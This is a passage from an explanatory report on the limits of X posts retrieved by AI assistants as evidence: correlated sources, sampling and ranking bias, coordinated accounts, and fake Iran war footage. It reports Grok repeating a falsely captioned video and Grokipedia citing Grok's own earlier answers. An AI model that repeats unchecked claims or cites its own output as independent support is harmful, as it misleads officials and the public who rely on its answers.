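Beyond some point, further agreement can make a claim less likely to be true. Suppose the channel works properly 98% of the time, and each post then independently supports the drone claim with probability 80% if it is true and 40% if it is false. The other 2% of the time, every post supports the claim whether or not it is true. Starting from 10% again, the probability that the claim is true is 18% after one supporting post, 56% after six out of six, 41% after ten out of ten, and 15% after twenty out of twenty. A working channel would almost always include a few dissenting posts among twenty, so perfect agreement suggests that something is wrong with the channel. This reasoning holds only if the search would have returned dissenting posts. If the assistant searched for "drone strike depot", its own query may have produced much of the agreement.

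### Juries that share their evidence

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority of an 11-person jury is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98%.

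Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that real jurors do not observe the crime but all see the same body of evidence, so their votes depend on the facts only through that evidence. In their model, as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads a competent juror one time in ten, even a jury of a million has no more than a 90% chance of being right. Everyone who reads an assistant's answer likewise relies on the same retrieved set, so agreement among many officials adds little evidence that the answer is correct.

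The theorem requires jurors to judge independently, and they may well do so if whatever they share, such as a forged photograph, is treated as part of the question they have to answer. But if the forgery is convincing, most jurors will probably be wrong, and a larger jury is then more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and they doubt the theorem's conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

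### Whether a follower's belief is evidence

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in terms of a novice who must choose between disagreeing experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether the novice should side with the larger group, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Write *X* for the guru's belief in *H* and *Y* for a follower's. The two beliefs together multiply the novice's odds by

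[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)].

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether *H* is true or false, so both probabilities in the second bracket are 1 and the follower adds nothing. Someone who echoes the guru only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether *H* is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add weight, the second person must be more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it is false, perhaps because she saw the event herself, or because she examined the guru's reasons and would have rejected bad ones.

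David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that people who take their beliefs from others can sometimes add evidence, and gives a qualified defence of going by the number of people who hold a view. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, set out his main example, a weather forecaster whose followers repeat every forecast. The followers may know nothing about weather but still be good judges of forecasters. Their choice of whom to follow is then evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and so, indirectly, evidence about the weather.

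Suppose a new account is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good account posts a claim like this with probability 80% if it is true and 20% if it is false, while a worthless one posts it half the time either way. If the claim initially has a 10% probability of being true, the account's post raises that to about 17%. A neighbour then reposts it without considering whether the claim is true. She reposts 60% of what good accounts write and 20% of what worthless ones write, because she has a rough idea of which accounts are good. Her repost raises the probability to about 23%. But any number of reposts from neighbours like her could only convince the official that the account is good, which would raise the probability to just 31%.

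Coady is right that a repost can be evidence, but his example doesn't refute Goldman's algebra, because the neighbour in it is not a non-discriminating reflector. From the official's position, she is somewhat more likely to repost a true claim than a false one, because a true claim is more likely to have come from a good account. On X, people often repost strangers, and most of them probably know less than this neighbour does about the accounts they repost.

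Jennifer Lackey has also defended some dependent beliefs, arguing that a person who checks a source before relying on it contributes that check. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies with a case about sexing chickens. Millions of people judge by the bird's strut and one woman judges by its head movements. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either. If the millions say male and she says female, an onlooker who knows all this has no reason to favour the millions, because after the first person who used the strut, the rest were certain to agree. Barnett proposes that, in general, a further opinion adds nothing if the onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. This test is practical for a feed. If an account reposts everything a ministry publishes, its next repost adds nothing once the ministry's own post has been counted.

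### When a second source is worse than the first one again

It seems obvious that two sources are better than one source twice, but Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this is not always so. In their model an instrument is either perfectly truthful, with probability *r*, or it answers at random and says yes with probability *a*. Two yeses from separate instruments confirm a claim more than two from the same instrument only if

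(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) < 1/2.

Suppose *r* = 20%, *a* = 10%, and a claim with a 10% prior probability is tested directly. Two positive results from one instrument raise that probability to 74%, while one positive result from each of two instruments raises it only to 58%. A random instrument would give two positive results only once in a hundred tries, so the repeated result is good evidence that the instrument works.

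The result depends on assuming that a bad source answers at random, but liars and propagandists repeat their story as steadily as an honest witness. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled bad sources as systematically biased and found that variety helped again, although the result was less clear-cut when independence was a matter of degree. Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, let good sources make random errors and biased ones sometimes report against their bias. Variety could still fail to help, but over a considerably smaller range of cases. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, however, found failures in more circumstances than earlier work had suggested, and at any level of reliability.

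These exceptions give an official little reason to rely on a single feed. They apply to comparisons between equal numbers of agreeing reports when the reader knows the error rates. The main worry with a feed is that a source may be consistently wrong, and more reports from that source would not expose the error.

### Curveball

Curveball was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost a hundred reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, a National Intelligence Estimate (the most authoritative kind of US assessment) stated that Iraq had such facilities.

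In March 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found that virtually all the intelligence on the mobile factories came from Curveball, and that he had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service had not tried to validate him. The estimate given to policymakers also omitted how heavily it relied on one man and that there were serious doubts about him.

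A hundred reports from one person can raise the odds of a claim only so far, just as a hundred posts from one channel can. If an asylum seeker in Curveball's position had a one in ten chance of inventing such a story, nothing he said could by itself raise the odds more than tenfold, which would take a claim from a 10% probability to about 53%. Raising it further required evidence from somebody else. Other informants seemed to support him, and when Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited four human sources. One was Curveball, and another was an Iraqi major whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled a fabricator nine months earlier without withdrawing his report.

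Strictly speaking, Curveball's hundred reports were single-source reporting, whereas in circular reporting one original claim returns through several channels and looks like several confirmations. The remedy for both is to trace each report to the person who first made the claim. NATO's "confirmed" grade is meant to require this check.

Policymakers who read only the estimate could not have traced anything. Pilditch and colleagues describe a simpler version of this problem. Danny has heard about the storm from both friends, and a listener hears only Danny. How much weight the listener should give Danny's report depends on whether the friends read the same forecast and whether Danny allowed for that. The listener cannot use the standard Bayesian method to calculate that weight from the rest of the network, and has to supply figures for how Danny handles overlapping reports. An assistant that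 condenses forty posts into a paragraph is in Danny's position, and few officials could say how it treats duplicates.

The calculation is even harder for real social networks because nobody outside the platform knows who heard what from whom, and because the networks contain loops, which the standard method does not allow.

### Grok as a source for Grokipedia

AI-written text can also create such a loop. In the depot case, an assistant might tell a user that a drone hit the depot, and the user might post the answer. The next search could then retrieve that post as another report of the strike, even though the claim came only from harbourlight_77.

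Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia that Musk launched on 27 October 2025, is a measured example of part of this loop. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 of its articles, nearly all of them, within three days of the launch and examined the citations. The articles cited posts by @grok, the chatbot's account on X, 232 times, whereas Wikipedia never cited that account. Another 1,050 citations were to conversations with Grok that users had shared publicly.

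The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium, cites one of those conversations to support a sentence about the aftermath of a 1999 scandal over dioxin in food and its effect on public trust. The conversation begins with a user asking Grok to dig up some dirt on Verhofstadt, and Grok ends its answer by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative". The scandal was real, so the sentence may well be accurate. But readers have to follow the citation to learn that the source is an earlier answer from Grok, written for someone who wanted damaging material.

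Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest the name "LLM auto-citogenesis" for this practice, in which users get a language model to write text on another site and a model of the same family then cites it. Their other figures imply that Grokipedia had over 40 million citations, so citations to Grok's own words were rare, at roughly one in 30,000. But they counted only direct links, so they would have missed any post or news article that repeated a Grok answer without saying so.

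The study did not test whether Grok later retrieved those articles, which would complete the loop. A developer could make that possible by limiting Grok's web search to Grokipedia, as SpaceXSI's example does. Nothing public shows that a government assistant uses that setting. If one did, an official could check an answer from X against a Grokipedia article and find that they agreed, when in fact both came from Grok.

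## Who and what the feed leaves out

Tracing posts to their origins can show that ten of them come from one person, but it provides no information about people who never posted. On the night of the depot fire, these might include a watchman with no account and a crane driver who reads X every day but has never posted.

The retrieved set behind an answer is a sample that has been through three rounds of selection. Some members of a population use the platform, some of those users post, and the search returns a few of their posts. If each round were random, a few dozen posts would still give a rough picture of the population, but none of them is. For the United States, the first two rounds look roughly like this:

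| Out of 1,000 US adults | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Ever use X | 180 |
| Use X and post there | about 63 |
| Use X and post at least some politics there | about 25 |

The first row comes from a 2026 survey. The other two apply shares from a 2024 survey to it, so they are approximate.

### From the population to the users

Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,511 adults in the first half of 2026, and 18% said they ever use X. The share was 23% in 2021, the year before Musk bought the company, and 21% in 2025. Pew changed the ways people could respond in 2023 and 2024, which may explain part of the earlier decline but not the latest one. YouTube reached 84% of adults and Facebook 70%. No single rival has taken X's place. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Pew Research Center, 2025) put Threads at 8%, Bluesky at 4% and Truth Social at 3%.

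Age makes the biggest difference to who uses X. In 2026, 31% of adults under 30 used it, compared with 7% of those aged 65 and over. Men were more likely to use it than women (23% against 14%), city dwellers more likely than rural residents (21% against 14%), and people earning over $100,000 more likely than those earning under $30,000 (24% against 14%). These differences hardly matter if an official wants to know whether a depot is on fire, but they matter a great deal in a heatwave, when the people most at risk are old and few of them are on X to describe it.

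The gaps can be much larger abroad. China has blocked the service since 2009 and Russia since March 2022. An official who asks what Russians think of a new offensive will hear mostly from exiles, foreigners and people willing to get around the ban.

Language narrows the sample too. X's *Search Operators*, a reference page for developers, lists 51 languages that a search can filter by, but not Pashto, Swahili or Burmese. A keyword search can still find posts in those languages if the query uses words they contain. But a developer can't request all recent posts in Pashto, and an assistant that writes its queries in English may find only what English speakers wrote about an Afghan village.

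### From the users to the people who post

According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans Navigate Politics on TikTok, X, Facebook and Instagram*, 65% of American X users never post, and only 14% post at least some political content.

A few of those who do post write almost everything. In the summer of 2021, a quarter of American users produced 97% of tweets by US adults, according to another Pew study, reported in The Star's *On Twitter, a minority of users are responsible for the majority* (2021). That study, Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter*, used 1,026 survey respondents who shared a valid account name, so it could count their posts without relying on their memory. The figure predates Musk's purchase, but posting is still uneven in newer data. *The Community Archive* (2026) holds 5.4 million posts from 244 accounts, and the busiest fifth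 wrote 64% of them. The two shares aren't comparable, because the archive isn't a representative sample of users.

Between 2020 and 2024, political posting on Twitter/X shifted further toward Republicans than the user base did. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) uses two large national election surveys that asked people how they had voted, whether they used the platform, and how often they posted about politics there. Weighted by how much each person posted, the results leaned Democratic by about 45 percentage points in 2020 and slightly Republican in 2024, a swing of about 50 points. Democrats posted far less but kept visiting, and users as a whole went from clearly to slightly Democratic.

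Törnberg had to convert survey answers such as "multiple times per day" into rough numbers of posts, and few respondents post that often, so the size of the swing is uncertain, though its direction probably isn't. In Pew's 2026 survey, 20% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats used X, so an official who checked only who uses it would think it politically balanced, but the posts are not. An assistant that summarised American political posts in 2020 and again in 2024 would have reported a huge change in public mood, when much of the change was in who was still posting.

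Törnberg also found that people who felt warmly towards their own party and coldly towards the other posted the most. Moderates posted the least, so even a feed with equal numbers of posts from each side would make the country look more divided than it is.

### From the posts to the few the search returns

Grok often cites X in its answers to public users. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of chatbot conversations that users had shared, includes 8,242 Grok conversations with sources. These conversations cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia, one of the next most common sources, 12,507 times. Most of the other leading sources were news outlets. A typical exchange cited fewer than five sources. The conversations came from the consumer product, so they don't show what a government edition retrieves.

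*Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) compared posts about Syria collected over four weeks from Twitter's free filtered stream and from its "Firehose", the expensive service that delivered every public post. Both collections used the same search terms. The free stream returned 43.5% of the matching posts on an average day, and a smaller share when activity spiked, because Twitter capped the stream at 1% of all posts on the platform.

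The missing posts weren't a random selection. Morstatter and colleagues drew random samples of the same size from the Firehose, and these identified the ten most popular hashtags much better than the free stream did. On some days the stream's short lists ran in roughly the opposite order to the real ones, though its longer lists were much more accurate. On an average day it identified only about four of the ten most widely reposted accounts. An assistant that reads a few dozen posts and names the main voices in a debate is attempting the kind of task the stream did worst.

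Twitter also offered a 1% sample of all posts, which it described as random. Pfeffer, Mayer and Morstatter (2019), in *Twitter's tampered samples*, showed that outsiders could deliberately get their posts into it. They raised a post's chance of selection from 1% to as much as 80%, so 100 posts in the sample might represent 125 posts on the platform rather than the 10,000 an analyst would assume. A hundred accounts were enough to distort the sample for #trump during the November 2016 election. Some automated accounts were also over-represented or missing by accident. A buyer of the data would have had no reason to suspect any of this, because Twitter didn't disclose how it chose the sample.

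The best evidence in the platform's favour comes from Pfeffer, Mooseder and colleagues (2022), who tested the search service that Twitter then gave to academics in *This Sample seems to be good enough!*. They sent 3,400 posts containing a made-up string of characters from ten accounts, and the search found every one. They also looked for posts they had saved about a decade earlier. The search failed to return roughly 91,000 of these, but all except 421 of the missing posts had been deleted or made private. A platform search can therefore be nearly complete, but the quality of access varied between products and did not always match the price. A paid service returned about 3% fewer posts than the academic one for the same queries.

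Twitter closed the academic service to new users in 2023. X now lets all developers search the past seven days, while customers who pay per use or hold an enterprise contract can search back to 2006. Each request can return up to 100 posts from the past week or 500 from the full archive, and developers can page through larger results. Complete results would help an assistant only if it read them all, and Grok usually fetches a few dozen posts.

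Even a complete search covers only posts that still exist when someone runs it. Pfeffer and colleagues found that 6.1% of posts were gone within a day and 10.8% within ten days. People delete posts because of typos, but frightened witnesses and people caught in a lie may delete theirs too. Summaries written on Monday and Tuesday can therefore differ even if the facts haven't changed.

This loss complicates record-keeping. In 2022, Twitter's developer agreement required anyone who stored posts to delete them if their authors did. An intelligence agency bound by the one-year rule in ICD 206 would need terms that let it meet both obligations, or it could lose the evidence for its judgment.

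### How ranking changes the answer

The order of search results matters more to an AI assistant than to a patient person, because the assistant may read only the first screen. *Quantifying Search Bias* (Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) audited Twitter's search with 25 political queries during a week in December 2015 that included two presidential debates. Its method separates the slant of the posts that match a query from the slant that ranking adds.

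Suppose a search matches five posts, three leaning Democratic (+1) and two leaning Republican (−1). Their average, the input bias, is +0.2. If the search puts the two Republican posts first, the average is −1 after one result, −1 after two, −0.33 after three, 0 after four and +0.2 after five. Kulshrestha and colleagues average these five running averages, which gives the top results more weight, as readers do. The resulting output bias is about −0.43, so the ranking has shifted the bias by about −0.63 without removing or changing any posts.

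The real posts leaned Democratic on average, and the ranking shifted and sometimes reversed this slant. For the most popular candidates in both parties, the matching posts leaned towards the opposing party. The ranking softened that slant for the leading Democrat and strengthened it for the leading Republican. Differently worded queries about the same debate also gave noticeably different slants, which is particularly relevant to Grok because it writes its own queries. The audit is eleven years old and covers American politics, so its numbers don't carry over to X today, but its method does, and an agency could repeat the audit in an afternoon.

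Sorting posts by engagement (likes, reposts and replies) can make an uncommon experience look universal. Suppose a chemical leaks into a river and 2,000 people in the town downstream post about their tap water. For 1,900 of them the water looks normal, and their posts get a like or two each. The other 100 have brown water, and their posts get dozens of likes. A random sample of 20 posts would include about one report of brown water, but the 20 posts with the most engagement would all report it. So would the top 100, so fetching five times as many posts would make the answer look better supported without making it more representative.

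An official looking for problems might prefer the second list, since brown water shows up in it immediately, but they can't use it to estimate how many homes are affected.

Engagement is concentrated in a small share of accounts. *The Structure of Participation and Attention in Arabic-Language Hezbollah Discourse on X* (2026) covers 15,767 posts by 8,148 accounts from the first eight days of March 2026. The top 81 accounts drew 61.5% of all engagement and the top 815 drew 96.2%, leaving less than 4% for the other 90% of accounts. An assistant that took the top 44 posts would probably get very few, if any, from that 90%.

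Audits of the home feed, which X also ranks, give some idea of what engagement favours, though their findings differ on whether it favours popular accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the top ten posts in Twitter's engagement-based timeline with the top ten in chronological order. The engagement-based posts had far more likes and reposts but typically came from accounts with fewer followers. They also contained almost half as many links, which makes claims harder to trace. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 test accounts for six weeks during the 2024 US election and found that X skewed what they saw towards a few very popular users. Before Germany's 2025 election, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) found more content from the far-right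 AfD than from any other party in the default feed, partly because of engagement and partly for unidentified reasons.

Payment may also affect what the feed leaves out. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a setting, on by default, that puts posts from paying "blue-verified" accounts ahead of all others at one stage of recommendation. The audit lists this setting among the mechanisms that need further investigation. None of this work tested search, so it is unknown whether "Top" results in X Search behave the same way.

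Sorting by "Latest" avoids ranking by engagement, but on a busy subject the results can cover very little time. When Pfeffer and colleagues collected posts containing the word "Ukraine" in March 2022, 40 to 50 arrived every second. At that rate, the latest 44 posts would cover about one second.

### Why more posts don't fix it

Reading more posts seems the obvious remedy. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived a formula that shows when it fails. The error in a sample average is exactly

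*ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *f* is the share of the population that appears in the data, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the quantity, which is 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. The term *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between appearing in the data and the quantity. It is positive if people who would answer yes are more likely to appear. Random selection is the only reliable way to keep *ρ* very close to zero.

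Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. He found a correlation of about 0.005 in size between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey; it was negative, because Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their choice. He then imagined that 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, had stated their preference with a correlation of that size. With *f* = 0.01 the square root is √99, or 9.95, so the error is

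0.005 × 9.95 × 0.5 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 people has a typical error of the same size, since 0.5/√400 = 0.025. The other 2,299,600 responses add nothing to the accuracy, but they shrink the conventional margin of error to less than a tenth of a point, so the wrong answer looks almost certain.

In an evenly split electorate, a correlation of 0.005 between how people vote and whether they respond arises if 1.05% of one side responds and 0.95% of the other. This small difference produces an error of 2.5 points. If the sampled share and the correlation stay the same, the error is the same in a country of any size, but the apparent margin of error shrinks as the population grows. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

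In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*, 2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues show the paradox in real data. Three surveys asked American adults in early 2021 whether they had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, and the answers could be checked against a count of doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Survey | Responses | Overestimate in May 2021 |
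| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 a wave | 4 points |

In April, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were only as informative as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The CDC's count had delays, but even when Bradley and colleagues allowed for a 5% error in it, the two big surveys' estimates were at least 11 points too high.

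The trend was no more reliable than the level, because the errors of the two big surveys grew from a few points in January to double digits in May. Weighting, the usual correction, makes underrepresented groups count for more, but it wasn't enough. The Facebook survey had too few people without college degrees and didn't weight for education. The Census survey weighted for both education and race and still had large errors. Weighting would be even harder for an assistant reading X, because posts don't come with the author's age or education.

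The same formula applies to political posts. Suppose Americans are evenly split on a tariff, and 3% of its supporters post about it but only 2% of its opponents do. The people who post then favour the tariff 60% to 40%, a 10-point error. More than six million people would have posted, and counting each of them once would be about as accurate as asking 25 people at random. Counting posts could be worse, since the most committed people post most often.

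Nobody can calculate *ρ* from the posts alone, because the data include only people who posted. Meng could estimate it only because an election later provided the true figure. He also assumes that the recorded answers are honest, which is doubtful for a social network.

### Hurricane Sandy and Google Flu Trends

Absence from the data can itself be a sign of harm. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012, people sent more than 20 million tweets about it in under a week. Kate Crawford pointed out in *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (2013) that the largest number came from Manhattan, which made it look like the centre of the disaster. Few came from Breezy Point, Coney Island and the Rockaways, where the damage was worse. Manhattan had more people with smartphones and Twitter accounts, and as the blackouts went on, phones in the worst-hit places ran out of power. A relief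 agency that sent its lorries where the tweets were densest would have sent many of them to Manhattan instead of the places that needed them more.

Maps of this kind also depend on posts that carry a location. Only 1.45% of the posts in Morstatter and colleagues' Syria data had one, even though part of their search specifically targeted posts from inside the region. X's location filters match only tagged posts, so an assistant that searched within a few miles of a flooded town could miss nearly everything people there had written.

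Still, tweets about Sandy did contain useful information about damage. In *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* (2016), Yury Kryvasheyeu and colleagues used millions of messages to compare Twitter activity per person with later insurance and relief figures, and found that places with more activity per person had suffered more damage. An assistant that retrieves a few dozen posts can't measure activity per person from them, so it can't tell whether a district produced many posts because it was badly damaged or because its residents post a lot.

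From 2008, Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness, and Google published the estimates well ahead of the CDC's reports. Early estimates closely matched the official data, but by early 2013 they were about double the CDC's figures. David Lazer and colleagues found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

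Lazer and colleagues suspected that Google's improvements to its search engine were partly to blame. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes would have prompted more searches about flu from people who didn't have it. Google was changing the product for its customers, but the public-health estimate counted the extra searches as extra illness.

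A simple projection from three-week-old CDC data did better than Google's live flu estimate. Combining the two did better than either, so the search data were useful as a supplement. Google chose to stop publishing the estimates in 2015. An agency that tracks public mood through X depends on a company's product in the same way. If X changed its reply button or its prices, complaints about a ministry might double in a week without anyone becoming more dissatisfied.

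### What a skewed sample can and cannot answer

A sample doesn't have to be representative to show that something exists. If one clip of the depot fire is verified, the fire happened, regardless of the age or politics of the person who filmed it. Most of the feed's successes, such as early reports of earthquakes, are of this kind.

An empty search is harder to interpret. Suppose each witness independently has a 1% chance of writing a post that the search would return. With 300 witnesses, the chance of at least one such post is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so an empty search is fairly good evidence that nothing happened. With 20 witnesses, the chance is only 18%, and an empty search is very weak evidence. If the event also cuts the power or the phone network, it silences all the witnesses at once, and the calculation no longer holds, however many there are.

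| Question | What posts on X can contribute |
| --- | --- |
| Did anything happen here? | A yes, if one post survives checking. A no only where many people would have seen it and could have posted |
| What are people arguing about? | A partial list of the arguments, with no indication of how common each one is |
| How many people are hurt or homeless? | Individual cases to follow up, but no total |
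| Which district is worst hit? | Very little without knowing how many people there normally post |
| What does the public think? | The views of people who post. A random survey of 1,000 is far better |
| Is opinion changing? | Possibly a hint, but a change in who posts looks exactly the same |

An official can turn some of the weaker questions into stronger ones. The feed can't provide the measurement needed to answer "How bad is the flooding in the eastern districts?", but the official can instead ask for examples: "Has anyone posted a picture of water above a ground-floor window in the eastern districts, and where?" A rescue team could act on a single good one.

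## How coordinated accounts create false agreement

A feed can mislead an official by accident, but some people also distort feeds on purpose. They can use coordinated accounts to make a claim look widespread, both to human readers and in a search tool's results.

Coordinated accounts can create false agreement by outnumbering genuine posts. Suppose somebody wants officials to believe the drone story about the fuel depot and has 50 accounts post it ten times each. If there are only 60 genuine posts about the fire, the 500 coordinated ones make up 89% of the total, and a random draw of 40 posts would contain about 36 of them. If the fire had been in a capital city and 100,000 people had posted about it, the same campaign would make up only 0.5%, and the draw would probably contain none of its posts. A small campaign therefore does the most damage on obscure subjects. Researchers call a subject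 with little reliable text about it a data void.

On busier subjects, coordinated accounts can like and repost one another, which lifts their posts in any search sorted by engagement.

Coordinated accounts can also bury a subject under unrelated posts. In January 2026 Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government "floods X search results with porn whenever there is political unrest". *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he put the pool at 5 to 10 million accounts. During the protests against China's pandemic lockdowns in November 2022, people who searched Twitter for the names of major Chinese cities got escort and gambling adverts. A language model would probably ignore the adverts, but they would still take up places in the retrieved set, and the official might read that little was happening.

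### How many accounts there are

Most coordinated posting on X is spam. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) examined every post from May 2024 to March 2026 that X's classifier had labelled as Japanese. It found about a million accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese and classed 734,173 of them as coordinated. These accounts mostly posted wordings that several accounts used and at least one repeated. Such wordings made up 495 million posts, and one wording accounted for more than 65 million after the researchers removed emoji, links and spacing.

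The content was overwhelmingly non-political, and most reactions in the large threads came from the coordinated accounts. The numbers don't apply to all of X. When Ichikawa and colleagues ran the same test on Japanese-language accounts for one month, it flagged 10.7% of them, compared with 63% of the Chinese-language ones.

X's own figures are large but hard to interpret. *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year* (Cluley, 2026) reported that the company told British MPs it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam. In August 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which had posted about American AI and energy policy. In October it suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia, but it did not give a figure for each country (Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000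 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*).

None of these figures measures influence. DiResta (2026) makes this point in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, using six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 US midterms. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes. In October 2026, accounts from Spamouflage, a long-running China-linked campaign, posed as US voters. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, saw "no chance" that the campaign would tip a real political conversation, according to ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026).

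This is less reassuring when the reader is an assistant. People rarely see a post with no likes, but a search sorted by time can return it as readily as any other, and the model may count it as one more report.

Engagement can also be bought. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test of seven platforms in late 2025 for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga. For a few hundred euros, the researchers bought about 100,000 likes, comments, shares and views on posts they had created for the purpose. X did better than most of the platforms, removing 82% of the fake accounts within five weeks, but 43% of the fake engagement was still up after four weeks. Officials who ask about an event usually want the answer that day, long before platforms remove most of the fake activity.

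### Fake war footage and payment for views

The United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and by 2 March X had recorded its busiest day ever. Many people who came for news saw AI-generated videos, fabricated satellite images, footage of earlier wars or clips from video games, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. In EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said on 4 March that the war might already have produced more viral AI fakes than any previous conflict.

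Money explains much of this. X pays eligible users according to the views, likes and shares their posts attract, and anyone can buy the blue check that once meant Twitter had verified the account's owner. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage* describes the result as an incentive to publish fast and verify later, if ever. Bier said X had caught a man in Pakistan posting AI war videos from 31 hacked accounts, all renamed "Iran War Monitor" or something similar on 27 February. A hacked account can have years of ordinary posts, which make it look much more trustworthy than a new one to anyone grading sources.

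X responded with a 90-day suspension from its payment programme for anyone who posted AI-generated war videos without saying so, but the accounts stayed on the site. As RTÉ describes it, the rule also didn't cover real footage with a false caption. For example, a verified account presented a video of a fire in Glasgow as missile damage in Tel Aviv, and Grok repeated the claim to users who asked. Researchers saw little change at first. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) said in Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* that his feeds were "still flooded". One blue-check account's AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel had more views than Bier's announcement of the policy.

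ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) identified two coordinated networks on X, with 23 and 18 accounts, whose posts received more than a billion views in the first month of the war. Many of the accounts had names that made them look like news outlets or military sources. In one network, 82% of reposts were of other members' posts, and in the other, 91% were. All the accounts in the smaller network and many in the larger one had blue checks. Seven accounts shared the same image within 24 hours, with near-identical captions about the supposed death of Israel's prime minister.

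ISD couldn't tell whether the operators' motives were financial or political, and found no firm evidence that a state was behind either network. It also saw many influential accounts outside the networks posting similar fakes. Strangers who are paid for views have the same reason to post the same dramatic clip, so their posts can agree without coordination and still add almost no evidence. A tool that removed every coordinated account would leave these posts in place.

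The weight that Grok's search gives to blue checks or likes isn't public. According to RTÉ, when a user asked Grok how it found information on subjects like Iran, it replied that it prioritised posts on X with "verified posts or high engagement" as its criteria. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own workings, but if this answer was right, people could pay to meet either criterion.

### The Associated Press hack

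A single account can sometimes move markets. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by about 145 points, or 1%, within minutes, and recovered almost as quickly once the agency and the White House denied the story. The S&P 500's shares briefly lost about $136 billion in value. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

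Many people blamed trading programs that scanned the news for alarming words and sold shares automatically. Human traders saw the tweet too, and nobody has established how much of the selling each group did. But programs that tracked only prices could have treated the first sales as a sign of bad news and sold as well, which would make the fall a case of circular reporting.

The agency's account deserved an A or a B for source reliability that morning, so the hackers' post looked reliable too. The other half of the grade, which rates the credibility of the report itself, would have helped more. Reporters work in the White House every day, and hundreds of people would have heard two explosions, so the absence of a second report was strong evidence against the first. The trading programs were not built to wait the minute or two needed to check for one, but an assistant for officials can wait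 that long if its developer instructs it to.

### What X's location labels revealed

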